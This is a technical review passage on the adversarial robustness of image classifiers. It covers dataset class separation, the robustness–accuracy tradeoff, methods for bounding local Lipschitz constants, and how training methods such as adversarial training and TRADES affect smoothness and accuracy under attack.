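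The measurements cover only the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 distance between two images is never smaller than their ℓ∞ distance, so the ℓ2 separation of CIFAR-10 is at least 0.212. But the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 requires a separation of more than 1, and the measurements do not show whether CIFAR-10 meets that requirement.

### The images that Yang and colleagues removed

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few faulty images. One SVHN photograph appears twice in the training set, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. A second, very noisy image is labelled as a 5 and a near-identical one as a 1, and Yang and colleagues consider the 1 clearly wrong. They removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other training images are very noisy.

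With these images included, the smallest distance in both datasets would be zero, and the theorem would not apply at any radius. Removing them affects accuracy very little. A classifier that is perfectly robust on all the other images can fail on at most 3 SVHN training images (0.004%). For Restricted ImageNet, the limit is 8 of 257,748 images (0.003%), counting both copies of each duplicate.

In *OCCAM*, Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan (2025) looked for duplicate images with different labels in other datasets, because their method of assigning images to cheaper or more expensive classifiers also relies on separated classes. They found 3 among 20,000 images of CIFAR-100, 4 among 40,000 of Tiny ImageNet, 8 among 40,000 of ImageNet-1K and none in CIFAR-10. Strict r-separation therefore fails on three of these four datasets, but only because of about one image in every 5,000 to 10,000. Ding and colleagues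 define r-separation as a distance of at least r between classes, whereas Yang and colleagues use 2r, so the two papers' values of r are not interchangeable.

They also compared images by the features that trained networks extract, and found that images of different classes are typically some distance apart in feature space too. This is weaker support for robustness than it may appear, because a tiny change to the pixels can move an image a long way in a network's feature space, which is how adversarial examples work.

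### Networks trained on the test images

The function f is not a neural network, and the theorem does not show whether an ordinary network could behave like it. Yang and colleagues checked this by training networks with access to the test set. They used standard architectures and an existing robust training method. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, the architecture was a residual network with 40 layers and ten times the usual width. The attacks used the radii ε from the table of distances above.

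| Dataset | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| SVHN | 99.90% | 100% |
| MNIST | 99.98% | 99.99% |

The results rule out the possibility that the shortfall arises because the network is too small or too rigid to be both accurate and robust on the CIFAR-10 test images, or because the training procedure can never find suitable weights. In either case, training on the test images would not have helped, as it did. Without those images, the same method reached 41.75% accuracy under attack.

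These figures don't show that anyone can learn such a network from the training images alone, because a network trained on the correct label of every test image can memorize those labels, along with the labels of the points in the ball around each image. They also don't prove that the networks are robust at every point, since they come from an attack. And a network large enough to fit these images smoothly may not be large enough to fit every image that the distribution could produce, as a later section discusses.

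### The conflict with Tsipras and colleagues

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy. They suggested that the two goals may be inherently opposed, so the training algorithm need not be at fault. As Yang and colleagues describe the construction, each input has one feature that equals the correct label but is occasionally flipped. The other features are noisy, each following a bell curve centred at r for one class and at −r for the other.

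An example with invented numbers shows how this forces a tradeoff. Suppose the first feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, and there are 1,000 noisy features with a standard deviation of 1 and r = 0.1. Each noisy feature is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can move the centre of the noisy features from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes the sign of their average wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is immune, because a change of 0.2 cannot flip that feature's sign, but it is right only 95% of the time. To exceed 95% on clean inputs, a classifier has to use the features that the attacker can reverse.

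This does not contradict the theorem, because the distribution is not r-separated for any r above zero. The noisy features follow normal distributions, which are unbounded, so any combination of their values can occur in either class, and the first feature sometimes has the wrong sign. The same input can therefore belong to either class, and no classifier could reach 100% accuracy even without an attacker. Yang and colleagues argue that image datasets differ because their classes are separated. They add that the result of Tsipras and colleagues holds only when ε is at least 2r, whereas ε is far smaller than r in the image datasets. They conclude that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to image classification.

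The comparison of ε with r is not convincing as it stands, because r has two different meanings. It is half the distance between the two classes' average values of a single feature in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, but half the smallest distance between two whole images in the image datasets. Every image could be far from every other even if the classes differed very little in the average value of any one pixel. In that case, an attacker might still be able to reverse many weakly predictive features at once.

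### Samples and supports

The theorem applies only if the supports of the classes are far apart, but Yang and colleagues could measure only samples. They acknowledge that their results therefore do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They argue that if very similar images of different classes do exist, they must be rare, because none appeared in the test sets. They also cite two studies that used optimal transport, a mathematical method for comparing distributions, to compute the lowest possible robust error on standard datasets and found that it was zero at typical radii.

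None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within 0.062 of a differently labelled training image, so probably less than about 0.03% of images in the whole distribution are. This estimate covers only distances to the 50,000 training images, not to every possible image of another class.

The difference matters greatly when inputs have many dimensions. Consider a sample of 50,000 points from the invented version of Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, half from each class. Two points are within 2ε = 0.4 of each other in the ℓ∞ norm only if they differ by at most 0.4 on every one of the 1,000 noisy features, which practically never happens. A calculation with the normal distribution shows that the closest two points from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 3 apart, over seven times the required distance. The sample would easily pass the test for r-separation, even though the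 classes overlap completely and the tradeoff is unavoidable. Measured separation is therefore compatible with the theorem's condition but can't show that it holds.

Yang and colleagues ran an experiment that also supports this, although they drew a different conclusion from it. They replaced the labels in each dataset with random ones and measured the smallest distances again.

| Dataset | 2ε | Original labels, train–train | Random labels, train–train | Random labels, test–train |
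|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Random labels reduced the smallest distance between training images with different labels in all four datasets, and Yang and colleagues concluded that real classes are further apart than random groups of images. This is true of the most similar pairs, but on CIFAR-10 the average distance from a training image to its nearest differently labelled neighbour hardly changed, from 0.479 with the original labels to 0.476 with random ones. Most of the separation in this dataset arises because any two photographs differ considerably somewhere, whatever they show.

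Yang and colleagues did not compare these distances with 2ε, but doing so leads to a stronger conclusion. Randomly labelled CIFAR-10 and MNIST both still meet the condition. For CIFAR-10, the distances are 0.125 and 0.098, and 2ε is 0.062. By the theorem, there is a smooth function that gives every CIFAR-10 training image its random label, with a robust accuracy of 100% at the usual radius. But no method could learn from those images to predict the random labels of new ones, so any classifier would be right on about 10% of new images. Separation therefore guarantees that a robust and accurate classifier exists for a given set of images, but not that it can be learned from examples.

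Images of different classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for a classifier to be both robust and accurate on the dataset, but real networks could still fail because the 50,000 training images contain too little information about where the classes lie.

### The reviewers' objections

A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper considered r-separation a strong assumption that is unlikely to hold in practice. Real images vary in lighting and lens conditions and contain partly hidden objects, whereas benchmark datasets have been cleaned up. Yang and colleagues partly agree, warning in the paper that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security and that small-norm perturbations are only a small part of what an attacker could do.

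There is little evidence to settle the matter. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on how properties of data affect robustness in *It Is All About Data* (2023). They found that greater distance between classes is desirable, but that researchers have no standard way to measure it on actual datasets. The smallest distance between classes is especially fragile, since one mislabelled duplicate reduces it to zero. Chowdhury and Urner's margin rate is less sensitive to single images, but it too depends on a distribution that nobody can observe directly.

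The same NeurIPS reviewer objected that the classifier in the proof has to compare each new input with all the training data, which would be infeasible in practice or contrary to policy. Yang and colleagues answered that they intended the classifier to prove that separated data do not force a tradeoff, not for practical use. The reviewer accepted this in part and raised the paper's score. A second reviewer thought the paper's main strength was clarifying that the tradeoff is not intrinsic. A third wanted more explanation of why existing methods fail to be both robust and accurate.

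Storing the training data would not be enough to compute f, because f depends on the distance to the nearest input that the class could contain. A sample gives only the distance to the nearest training example, which makes the classifier an ordinary nearest-neighbour rule. Yang and colleagues point out that this rule matches the classifier based on f only if the supports are known or the sample is infinitely large.

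In the one-dimensional example, suppose the training set contains one input of class A, at 0.05, and one of class B, at 0.6. The nearest-neighbour rule puts the boundary halfway between them, at 0.325. A new input of class A at 0.2 is only 0.125 from this boundary, whereas it is 0.2 from the boundary of f. A few more examples would correct this in one dimension, but in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, 50,000 images leave most of the space around each class without examples.

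### Training with noise at the separation distance

If the classes of CIFAR-10 allow a robust classifier up to a radius of 0.106, the behaviour of trained networks might change at that distance. Siedel and colleagues looked for such a change using random noise instead of attacks. They trained wide residual networks on images with uniform noise of up to a chosen size added to every colour value, and tested them on images with noise of various sizes, including 0.106. Each figure in the table is an average over 20 training runs.

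| Largest noise in training | No noise in testing | Noise up to 0.106 | Noise up to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 59.3% | 37.5% |
| 0.05 | 90.4% | 83.8% | 65.3% |
| 0.07 | 88.6% | 88.3% | 77.3% |
| 0.106 | 86.1% | 88.2% | 86.1% |

An ordinary network lost about a third of its accuracy at a noise level where, according to the theorem, these images can be classified with no loss. Training with noise of up to 0.07 removed nearly all of this loss but lowered clean accuracy by three percentage points. Siedel and colleagues saw no sign that networks do well up to the separation distance and then fail beyond it.

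The theorem concerns the best possible classifier, not trained ones, so the absence of a break doesn't count against it. Random noise is also a poor test of the limit at r. An attacker at that distance can move an image directly toward the nearest image of another class, whereas random changes to 3,072 values almost never point that way.

The separation distance was also a poor guide to how much noise to use in training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was highest, at 91.9%, with noise of up to 0.01, about a tenth of the distance that the theorem allows. Accuracy without noise was 91.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant over 20 runs. On an artificial dataset with two input features, the best noise level was 0.007, nearly twice the allowed distance of 0.004, and the improvement from 99.53% to 99.78% was statistically significant. Siedel and colleagues suggest that most points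 in that dataset are much further from the other class than the two closest points are from each other, so noise beyond the limit affects few of them.

They also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier on the artificial dataset. Up to a training noise of 0.007, it was more accurate and more robust than their main method, a random forest, and adding noise to its training data made no difference. With 4,674 points in two dimensions, the sample covers the classes densely enough for the nearest training example to approximate the nearest possible input, so the classifier from the proof works in practice.

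## Measuring the local Lipschitz constant of a trained network

Computing the certificate m/2L requires a value of L for a particular network and image, and no known method computes that value efficiently. For a ReLU network, the local Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm among the linear pieces inside the ball, but a network with 100 hidden neurons can have up to 2^100 such pieces, or about 10^30.

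Luo and colleagues review two results that make a fast general method unlikely. Virmaux and Scaman showed in 2018 that computing the constant is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every network would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Jordan and Dimakis showed that no fast general method can even approximate the constant well, if a widely held assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve is true. Their program, LipMIP, computes exact constants for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms by treating each neuron's on/off state as an integer variable, but it is too slow for large networks.

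This leaves two options. Searching for steep changes near the image gives a lower bound on the constant, because the search may miss a steeper change than any it finds. Proving that no change in the ball is steeper than some number gives an upper bound, which may be far above the true constant but is the only one of the two that can go into the certificate.

A function of one variable shows how different the values can be:

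f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x − 1)

The function f equals x for positive x, 0 between −1 and 0, and −x − 1 below −1. Its slope is never steeper than 1, so its global Lipschitz constant is 1, but its local constant on [−1, 0] is 0. A gradient-based search that starts at −0.3 finds a slope of zero and never moves, so it returns 0 even if the ball being searched extends far beyond the flat part.

### The empirical Lipschitz constant

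Yang and colleagues compare networks by what they call the empirical Lipschitz constant:

(1/n) · Σᵢ max over ‖x′ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′‖∞

The numerator adds up the absolute changes in all the scores, and the denominator is the largest change in any one colour value. If a perturbation of 0.02 lowers the cat score by 0.3, raises the dog score by 0.2 and raises the frog score by 0.1, the ratio is 0.6/0.02 = 30. The search for the maximum resembles PGD, but it raises this ratio instead of the loss:

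1. Start from a point x′ close to the image xᵢ. (At the image itself the ratio is 0/0.)
2. Compute the gradient of the ratio with respect to x′.
3. Move x′ by a step of ε/5 in the direction that raises the ratio, and project it back if it has left the ball.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ten times in all, and record the ratio.
5. Do the same for every image and take the average.

On CIFAR-10, ε is 0.031 and each step is 0.0062, or about 1.6 brightness levels. Ten steps add up to 2ε, enough to cross the permitted box from one side to the other.

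If the search found the true maximum K for an image, the prediction would be safe up to m/K or ε, whichever is smaller. The factor of 2 disappears because the ℓ1 sum already includes both the fall in the correct class's score and the rise in a rival's. But ten gradient steps can end at a lower local maximum or stall in a flat region, which makes K too small and the certified radius too large. So a network that is flat close to the image but steep slightly further away can appear smooth.

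The average can also hide a large constant at a single image. If 99 images have a constant of 10 and one has a constant of 1,000, the average is 19.9, the same as if all 100 had a constant of 19.9. In the first case, the network may be easy to attack at the one image with the large constant.

The measured constant also depends on the scale of the scores, and Yang and colleagues do not report the margins needed to interpret it. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks had similar constants (28.5 and 26.2) but very different accuracy under attack (21% and 44%). Different margins could explain this, as could a few images near which the scores change very steeply, or a search that worked better on one network.

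Lipschitz constants from different papers are rarely comparable, because the papers use different norms. In an image with 3,072 colour values, a perturbation that changes every value by the same amount is √3,072, or about 55, times as long in the ℓ2 norm as in the ℓ∞ norm. The same network can therefore have a constant up to 55 times larger when input changes are measured in ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2.

### CLEVER

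CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates the quantity used in Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate, which is the largest norm that the gradient of the difference between two class scores reaches within a ball around the input. It samples gradients at random points in the ball instead of using gradient ascent.

Luo and colleagues trace the method to a theorem about maxima. Suppose one draws a batch of random points from the ball, computes the gradient norm at each, keeps the largest, and repeats this for many batches. As the batches grow, the distribution of these maxima can approach only three types: Gumbel, Fréchet and reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull has a largest possible value. The gradient norm within the ball also has one, so CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima and uses its upper end point as the estimate. For example, if the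 maxima cluster just below 12 and none exceeds 11.9, the fitted end point might be 12.1.

This extrapolation can correct for a peak that the samples narrowly missed, but not for a steep region that they never entered. Suppose the gradient norm is about 10 in most of the ball and 1,000 in a region with a billionth of its volume. Half a million random points would miss that region with 99.95% probability, and the estimate would stay near 10. Regions this small are common in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball with 99% of the radius has only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume, so almost all uniform random points lie in the outermost 1% and leave the space closer to the image almost unsampled.

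The fitted end point can also lie above the true maximum, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Luo and colleagues consider such estimates scalable and often tight, but note that they provide no formal certificate.

### The product of the layer norms

The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' constants, which Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet. It holds because, for any functions f and g with Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g,

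‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − x′‖,

and the same step works for each further layer.

For the function relu(x) + relu(−x − 1), the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x − 1). A change of d in x changes the pair by (d, −d), which has length √2 · |d|, so the layer's norm is √2. The ReLUs have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The last layer adds the two numbers, and its norm is also √2. The product is 2, twice the true global constant. The product bound is loose because the last layer stretches a change by √2 only when both numbers move by the same amount in the same direction, and the first layer always moves them in opposite directions.

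The mismatch recurs between every pair of neighbouring layers. Virmaux and Scaman studied an idealized case in which the directions that neighbouring layers stretch most are random and independent. In that case, the product bound is too large by a factor of about π for each pair, or roughly 30,000 for ten layers. Luo and colleagues note that these directions are not independent in real networks, so the factor is only a rough guide.

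The product bound also depends on the constants used for the activation functions. Luo and colleagues found that earlier work used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, although its exact constant is 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 would make the bound about a million times larger.

### LipSDP

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, bounds all the layers together. It uses the fact that when a ReLU's input changes by v, its output changes by an amount a between 0 and v, which is equivalent to a(v − a) ≥ 0.

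In the example, let the input change by d, the first ReLU's output by a, and the second's by b. The two conditions are a(d − a) ≥ 0 and b(−d − b) ≥ 0, and f changes by a + b. Multiplying out confirms that

d² − (a + b)² = (d − a + b)² + 2 · a(d − a) + 2 · b(−d − b).

None of the three terms on the right can be negative, so (a + b)² is at most d² and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. This bound equals the exact global constant, whereas the product bound was 2.

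LipSDP automates the search for such a proof. It assigns each neuron a nonnegative multiplier (both are 2 in the example) and looks for the smallest L for which the remaining expression can never be negative. This is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which some matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, and standard software can solve it. The matrix has a row for every neuron, so the computation required grows quickly with network size.

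LipSDP allows every ReLU to have any slope from 0 to 1, so the resulting bound is global. For the example, the bound is 1 even on [−1, 0], where the function is flat.

### Using the input region, layer by layer

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, restrict the slopes to those that can occur within a given ℓ2 ball and replace the large semidefinite program with a small one for each layer. Their method works through the network as follows:

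1. For each neuron in the current layer, bound how fast its input can change per unit of change in the network's input. In the first layer, this is the ℓ2 norm of the neuron's weights.
2. Compute the neuron's input at the centre of the ball. Adding and subtracting the ball's radius times the bound from step 1 gives a range that the neuron's input cannot leave.
3. Use the range to limit the neuron's slope. If the range lies entirely below zero, a ReLU has slope 0. If it lies entirely above zero, the slope is 1. Otherwise it may be anything from 0 to 1.
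4. Solve a small semidefinite program for this layer's multipliers. It involves only the weights of this layer and the next, together with a matrix that summarizes all the earlier layers.
5. Update the summary matrix and go on to the next layer. After the last layer, the matrix gives the bound for the whole network.

In the example, when the ball around −0.5 has radius 0.4, the inputs of both ReLUs stay between −0.9 and −0.1, so both slopes are 0 and the bound is correctly 0. With a radius of 0.6, the inputs range from −1.1 to 0.1, so each slope could be 0 or 1. The bound returns to 1, which is also correct because the ball now extends beyond the flat part of the function.

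The problem can be split because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that, for any given multipliers, the large condition holds exactly when a chain of small ones does. But the method chooses each layer's multipliers without revising the earlier ones, so it can miss the best combination. The method has three versions: an accurate one with a multiplier for each neuron, a fast one with a single multiplier per layer, and one that replaces the semidefinite programs with a formula.

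Xu and Sivaranjani tested them on 20 randomly generated ReLU networks with five inputs and two outputs, in a ball of radius 1. The table shows two of the networks with 60 neurons per layer.

| Method | Bound, 15 layers | Time | Bound, 25 layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 4,524 | – | 106,596 | – |
| LipSDP | 16.2 | 101 s | 7.9 | 417 s |
| Local, accurate version | 28.3 | 41 s | 0.002 | 36 s |
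| Local, fast version | 35.0 | 16 s | 26.9 | 34 s |
| Local, formula only | 120.7 | 0.2 s | 206.0 | 0.3 s |

The accurate version gave a bound almost 4,000 times smaller than LipSDP's on the deeper network, but a larger bound than LipSDP's on the other network. It was tighter than LipSDP on only nine of the 20 networks. Using the input region helps greatly when it determines many slopes, but when it determines few, the loss from choosing multipliers one layer at a time can outweigh the gain. Both bounds are valid, so someone who can run both methods may use the smaller.

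The new method is more clearly superior in run time. Xu and Sivaranjani say that LipSDP's computation grows exponentially with depth. In their measurements with 60 neurons per layer, its run time rose more slowly than that, from 28 seconds for 10 layers to 211 for 20, but it still took over ten times as long as the accurate version of the new method on the 25-layer network. For networks of 30 layers or more, they had to run LipSDP on ten-layer pieces and multiply the results, which brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

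### How the bound depends on the radius

The gradient norm at the centre of the ball is a lower bound on the local constant, and training software can compute it almost instantly. Xu and Sivaranjani compared it with their upper bounds for balls of decreasing size. The networks had 128 neurons per layer and used the leaky ReLU, which has a slope of 0.01 instead of 0 for negative inputs. The table gives the accurate version's bounds.

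| Radius | 5 layers | 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 1,804,000 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 938,200 |
| 1/5 | 1.6 | 84,710 |
| 1/25 | 0.95 | 0.0090 |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 0.0021 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.0022 |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 |
| Gradient norm at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 |
| Product of layer norms | 67.0 | 30,700,000,000 |

At the smallest radius, the upper and lower bounds agree to the precision shown, so the local constant is known. At a radius of 1/5, the constant of the 30-layer network could be anything from 0.0015 to 84,710. The network might be steep somewhere in that ball, or the upper bound might be very loose, and we cannot tell which from these two numbers. A strong search for steep points could raise the lower bound.

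The bound for the 30-layer network falls by a factor of more than nine million when the radius shrinks from 1/5 to 1/25. This is probably because settled slopes in the early layers narrow the ranges in the later layers, which settles more slopes there. The same process in reverse would quickly loosen the bound once the ball is too large.

### An ordinary and a regularized network on MNIST

Xu and Sivaranjani also checked whether their bounds are related to robustness. They trained two MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, one normally and one with a penalty on the derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Both reached at least 98% clean accuracy. They attacked each network with 40 steps of PGD in the ℓ2 norm and used the fast version of their method to bound the local constants around 20 images. The table gives the average bound and the share of test images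 on which each network failed under attack.

| Radius | Bound, ordinary | Bound, regularized | Failures, ordinary | Failures, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/8 | 78.6 | 58.3 | 2.94% | 2.26% |
| 1/32 | 56.8 | 49.8 | 2.11% | 1.94% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

The regularized network had smaller bounds and fewer failures at every radius. Xu and Sivaranjani take this as evidence that their bounds capture robustness, but the differences in the bounds are not proportional to the differences in failure rates. At radius 1/256, the ordinary network's bound is 2.4 times as large, yet the two networks fail almost equally often, and most of these failures are probably images that they misclassify without any attack. The ordinary network fails more than twice as often at radius 1/2, although its bound is only 1.3 times as large. All 20 images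 also have practically the same bound at that radius, so the method no longer distinguishes between their surroundings. Only two networks were compared, and one was trained specifically to have small derivatives, so it is weak evidence that the network with smaller bounds also failed less often.

For the regularized network, Xu and Sivaranjani computed the ℓ2 certificate at each radius and kept the best result for each image. The average certified radius was 0.012, about six times what the product bound gave, and the largest was 0.021. Under a PGD attack with radius 0.5, the network still classified about 96% of the test images correctly. Between those distances, the predictions may be robust but unproven, or there may be adversarial examples that PGD did not find.

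These MNIST networks are small and fully connected, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work. Some other networks are designed to have a known Lipschitz bound. For the ordinary 40-layer residual networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the available measurements come from their ten-step search. A low value could mean that the network is smooth or that the search missed a larger value.

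## What training methods do to local Lipschitz constants

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images but does nothing to limit how fast the scores change around them. Yang and colleagues compared it with five methods that do impose some limit, and measured the empirical Lipschitz constants and the accuracy under attack of the resulting networks. On every image dataset, all five methods produced smoother networks than ordinary training. The Lipschitz constant itself takes too long to compute during training, so each method lowers a substitute instead. A network can have a low value of the substitute while its scores still change quickly somewhere in the ball around an image.

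### Penalties on slope and curvature

Gradient regularization penalizes the slope of the loss at each training image. If loss(x) is the loss at an input x, given the image's correct label, the method minimizes the average over the training images of

loss(x) + β · ‖∇loss(x)‖₂²

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Yang and colleagues used the version by Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, which avoids an expensive second differentiation. It takes a short step of length h from x in the direction d of the gradient, and replaces the squared norm with ((loss(x + hd) − loss(x))/h)².

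The penalty applies only at a single point, but an attacker can choose any point in the ball around it. In the earlier example with the ramp between x = 0 and x = 0.1, the penalty at x = 0.12 is zero because both scores are flat there, yet the prediction changes at x = 0.05, only 0.07 away.

The penalty also applies to the loss, not the scores. With two classes and a margin of m, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope is the slope of the margin divided by 1 + e^m. If the margin is 10 and its slope is 100, the slope of the loss is only about 0.0045. Doubling both scores would double the margin to 20 and its slope to 200, but the slope of the loss would fall to about 0.0000004. The penalty would almost vanish, but robustness would not improve because the decision boundary would not move.

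Finlay and Oberman reported that gradient regularization makes networks about as robust as adversarial training does, in a fraction of the training time. Yang and colleagues' results, given below, are much less favourable. The activation function may explain part of the disagreement. Wang (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that gradient regularization works far better with smooth activation functions than with ReLUs. On ImageNet, modern vision transformers with smooth activations reached 52% accuracy under attack when trained with a gradient penalty, compared with 56% for the best adversarial training, and used 60% as much computation. Smooth activation functions make the gradient change gradually, whereas in a ReLU network it is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the edge, so a small gradient at the image gives no information about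 the gradient in the next piece.

Locally linear regularization (LLR), which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2019, penalizes curvature. For a perturbation δ, it measures how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction:

g(δ) = | loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ · ∇loss(x) |

It then searches the ball for the perturbation δ* with the largest departure, and minimizes

loss(x) + λ · g(δ*) + μ · | δ* · ∇loss(x) |

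The λ term makes the loss nearly linear in the ball. A linear loss can still be very steep, so the μ term penalizes its slope, but only in the direction of δ*. Suppose the loss near an image is 5 + 100a + b², where a and b are the changes in two pixels. Only the b² term is nonlinear, so the search may return a perturbation that changes b and leaves a unchanged. The μ term is then zero, even though the loss rises by 100 per unit of a.

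Slope and curvature penalties complement each other because each limits only one term of the bound g + βr from the first section. Gradient regularization lowers g, the gradient norm at the image. A pure curvature penalty, such as the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied, lowers β, which here is the rate at which the gradient can change. If g is 1, β is 1,000 and r is 0.5, the bound is 501, and curvature accounts for 500 of it.

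### Methods that search the ball for a harmful change

Adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues put forward as a defence, replaces each training image with an attacked version. It minimizes the average of

max over x′ in the ball of loss(x′)

For every batch of images, the training program runs a PGD attack and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

Robust self-training, by Raghunathan and colleagues, keeps the original image as well:

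loss(x) + β · max over x′ of loss(x′)

The original method also uses unlabelled images. Yang and colleagues left these out so that all methods had the same data.

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, compares the network's output at the attacked image with its output at the original:

loss(x) + β · max over x′ of D(F(x), F(x′))

where D measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ. The correct label does not appear in the second term, so that term only encourages the output to stay the same throughout the ball. Of the five objectives, this is the closest to a penalty on the local Lipschitz constant. But it compares probabilities and not scores. If a cat's score leads by 20 at the image and by 10 at the attacked image, the probability of "cat" is above 99.99% at both, and the penalty is almost zero.

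Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, write adversarial training in a form that separates accuracy from stability:

loss(x) + λ · max over x′ of [ loss(x′) − loss(x) ]

With λ = 1, this is ordinary adversarial training. Robust self-training also fits the formula, since its objective is (1 + β) times the expression above with λ = β/(1 + β). This λ is always below 1, so in this sense robust self-training penalizes instability less than adversarial training does. At β = 2, the largest value that Yang and colleagues used, λ is 2/3.

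The term in brackets is at most ε times the local Lipschitz constant of the loss, so it is small when the loss is smooth. But a small term does not imply a small Lipschitz constant, because the loss can oscillate rapidly within the ball without ever rising much.

The maximum in each of these objectives also comes from a search of a few gradient steps. If the search misses the worst point in the ball, training does not correct the network's behavior at that point. The search also covers only the balls around the training images. Even there, the penalty competes with the classification loss. A network with the same output for every image would minimize any of the smoothness penalties, but the classification loss requires the scores to differ between classes. The weights β, λ and μ only set the trade-off between the two.

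### Smoothness and accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues trained a 40-layer wide residual network with each method on randomly cropped and mirrored CIFAR-10 images. They attacked the test images with ten PGD steps at a radius of 0.031. They also ran a multi-targeted attack, which takes each wrong class in turn and uses 20 steps to raise its score relative to that of the correct class. Unlike the loss, this score difference does not level off when the network is very confident, so its gradient remains useful to an attacker.

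| Training method | Empirical Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient regularization | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
| LLR | 94.7 | 91.4% | 22.1% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% | 42.1% |
| Robust self-training (β = 2) | 24.0 | 83.9% | 41.8% | 40.1% |
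| TRADES (β = 1) | 28.0 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 42.2% |
| TRADES (β = 3) | 22.4 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 44.5% |
| TRADES (β = 6) | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 46.1% |

The ordinary network has by far the largest constant and misclassifies every attacked image. TRADES with β = 6 reduces the constant more than 30-fold and gives the highest accuracy under both attacks. Each increase in the TRADES penalty lowers the constant and raises accuracy under attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness requires some local smoothness.

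LLR reduced the constant much less than the other methods, as expected from a penalty aimed mainly at curvature. Switching from PGD to the stronger attack lowered its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, compared with one to three for the other trained defences, so PGD overestimated LLR's robustness the most. However, its clean accuracy was only 2.4 points below the ordinary network's, which Yang and colleagues saw as a reason to try combining LLR with adversarial training or TRADES. They wrote their own implementation of LLR, so the method may be capable of better results.

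Some correlation between the local Lipschitz constant and accuracy under attack is expected because of how the two are measured. As Yang and colleagues point out, estimating the constant and attacking the network both involve searching for the direction in which the scores change most. Cases where one network is smoother than another but not more robust are therefore more informative.

### MNIST, house numbers and Restricted ImageNet

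On MNIST, Yang and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers and a larger one with four. The attacks used a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet. Each cell gives the empirical Lipschitz constant, followed by accuracy under PGD.

| Training method | MNIST, small network | MNIST, larger network | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.3 / 59.8% | 23.1 / 86.0% | 32,229 / 7.9% |
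| Gradient regularization | 26.1 / 91.0% | 20.3 / 93.7% | 887 / 62.1% |
| LLR | 30.4 / 92.1% | 9.8 / 95.1% | 4,796 / 52.5% |
| Adversarial training | 8.8 / 97.2% | 6.1 / 98.0% | 288 / 82.2% |
| TRADES (β = 1) | 9.7 / 96.6% | 4.7 / 98.1% | 2,145 / 79.9% |
| TRADES (β = 3) | 7.8 / 96.7% | 2.1 / 98.5% | 397 / 82.3% |
| TRADES (β = 6) | 2.9 / 93.7% | 1.4 / 98.7% | 201 / 82.1% |

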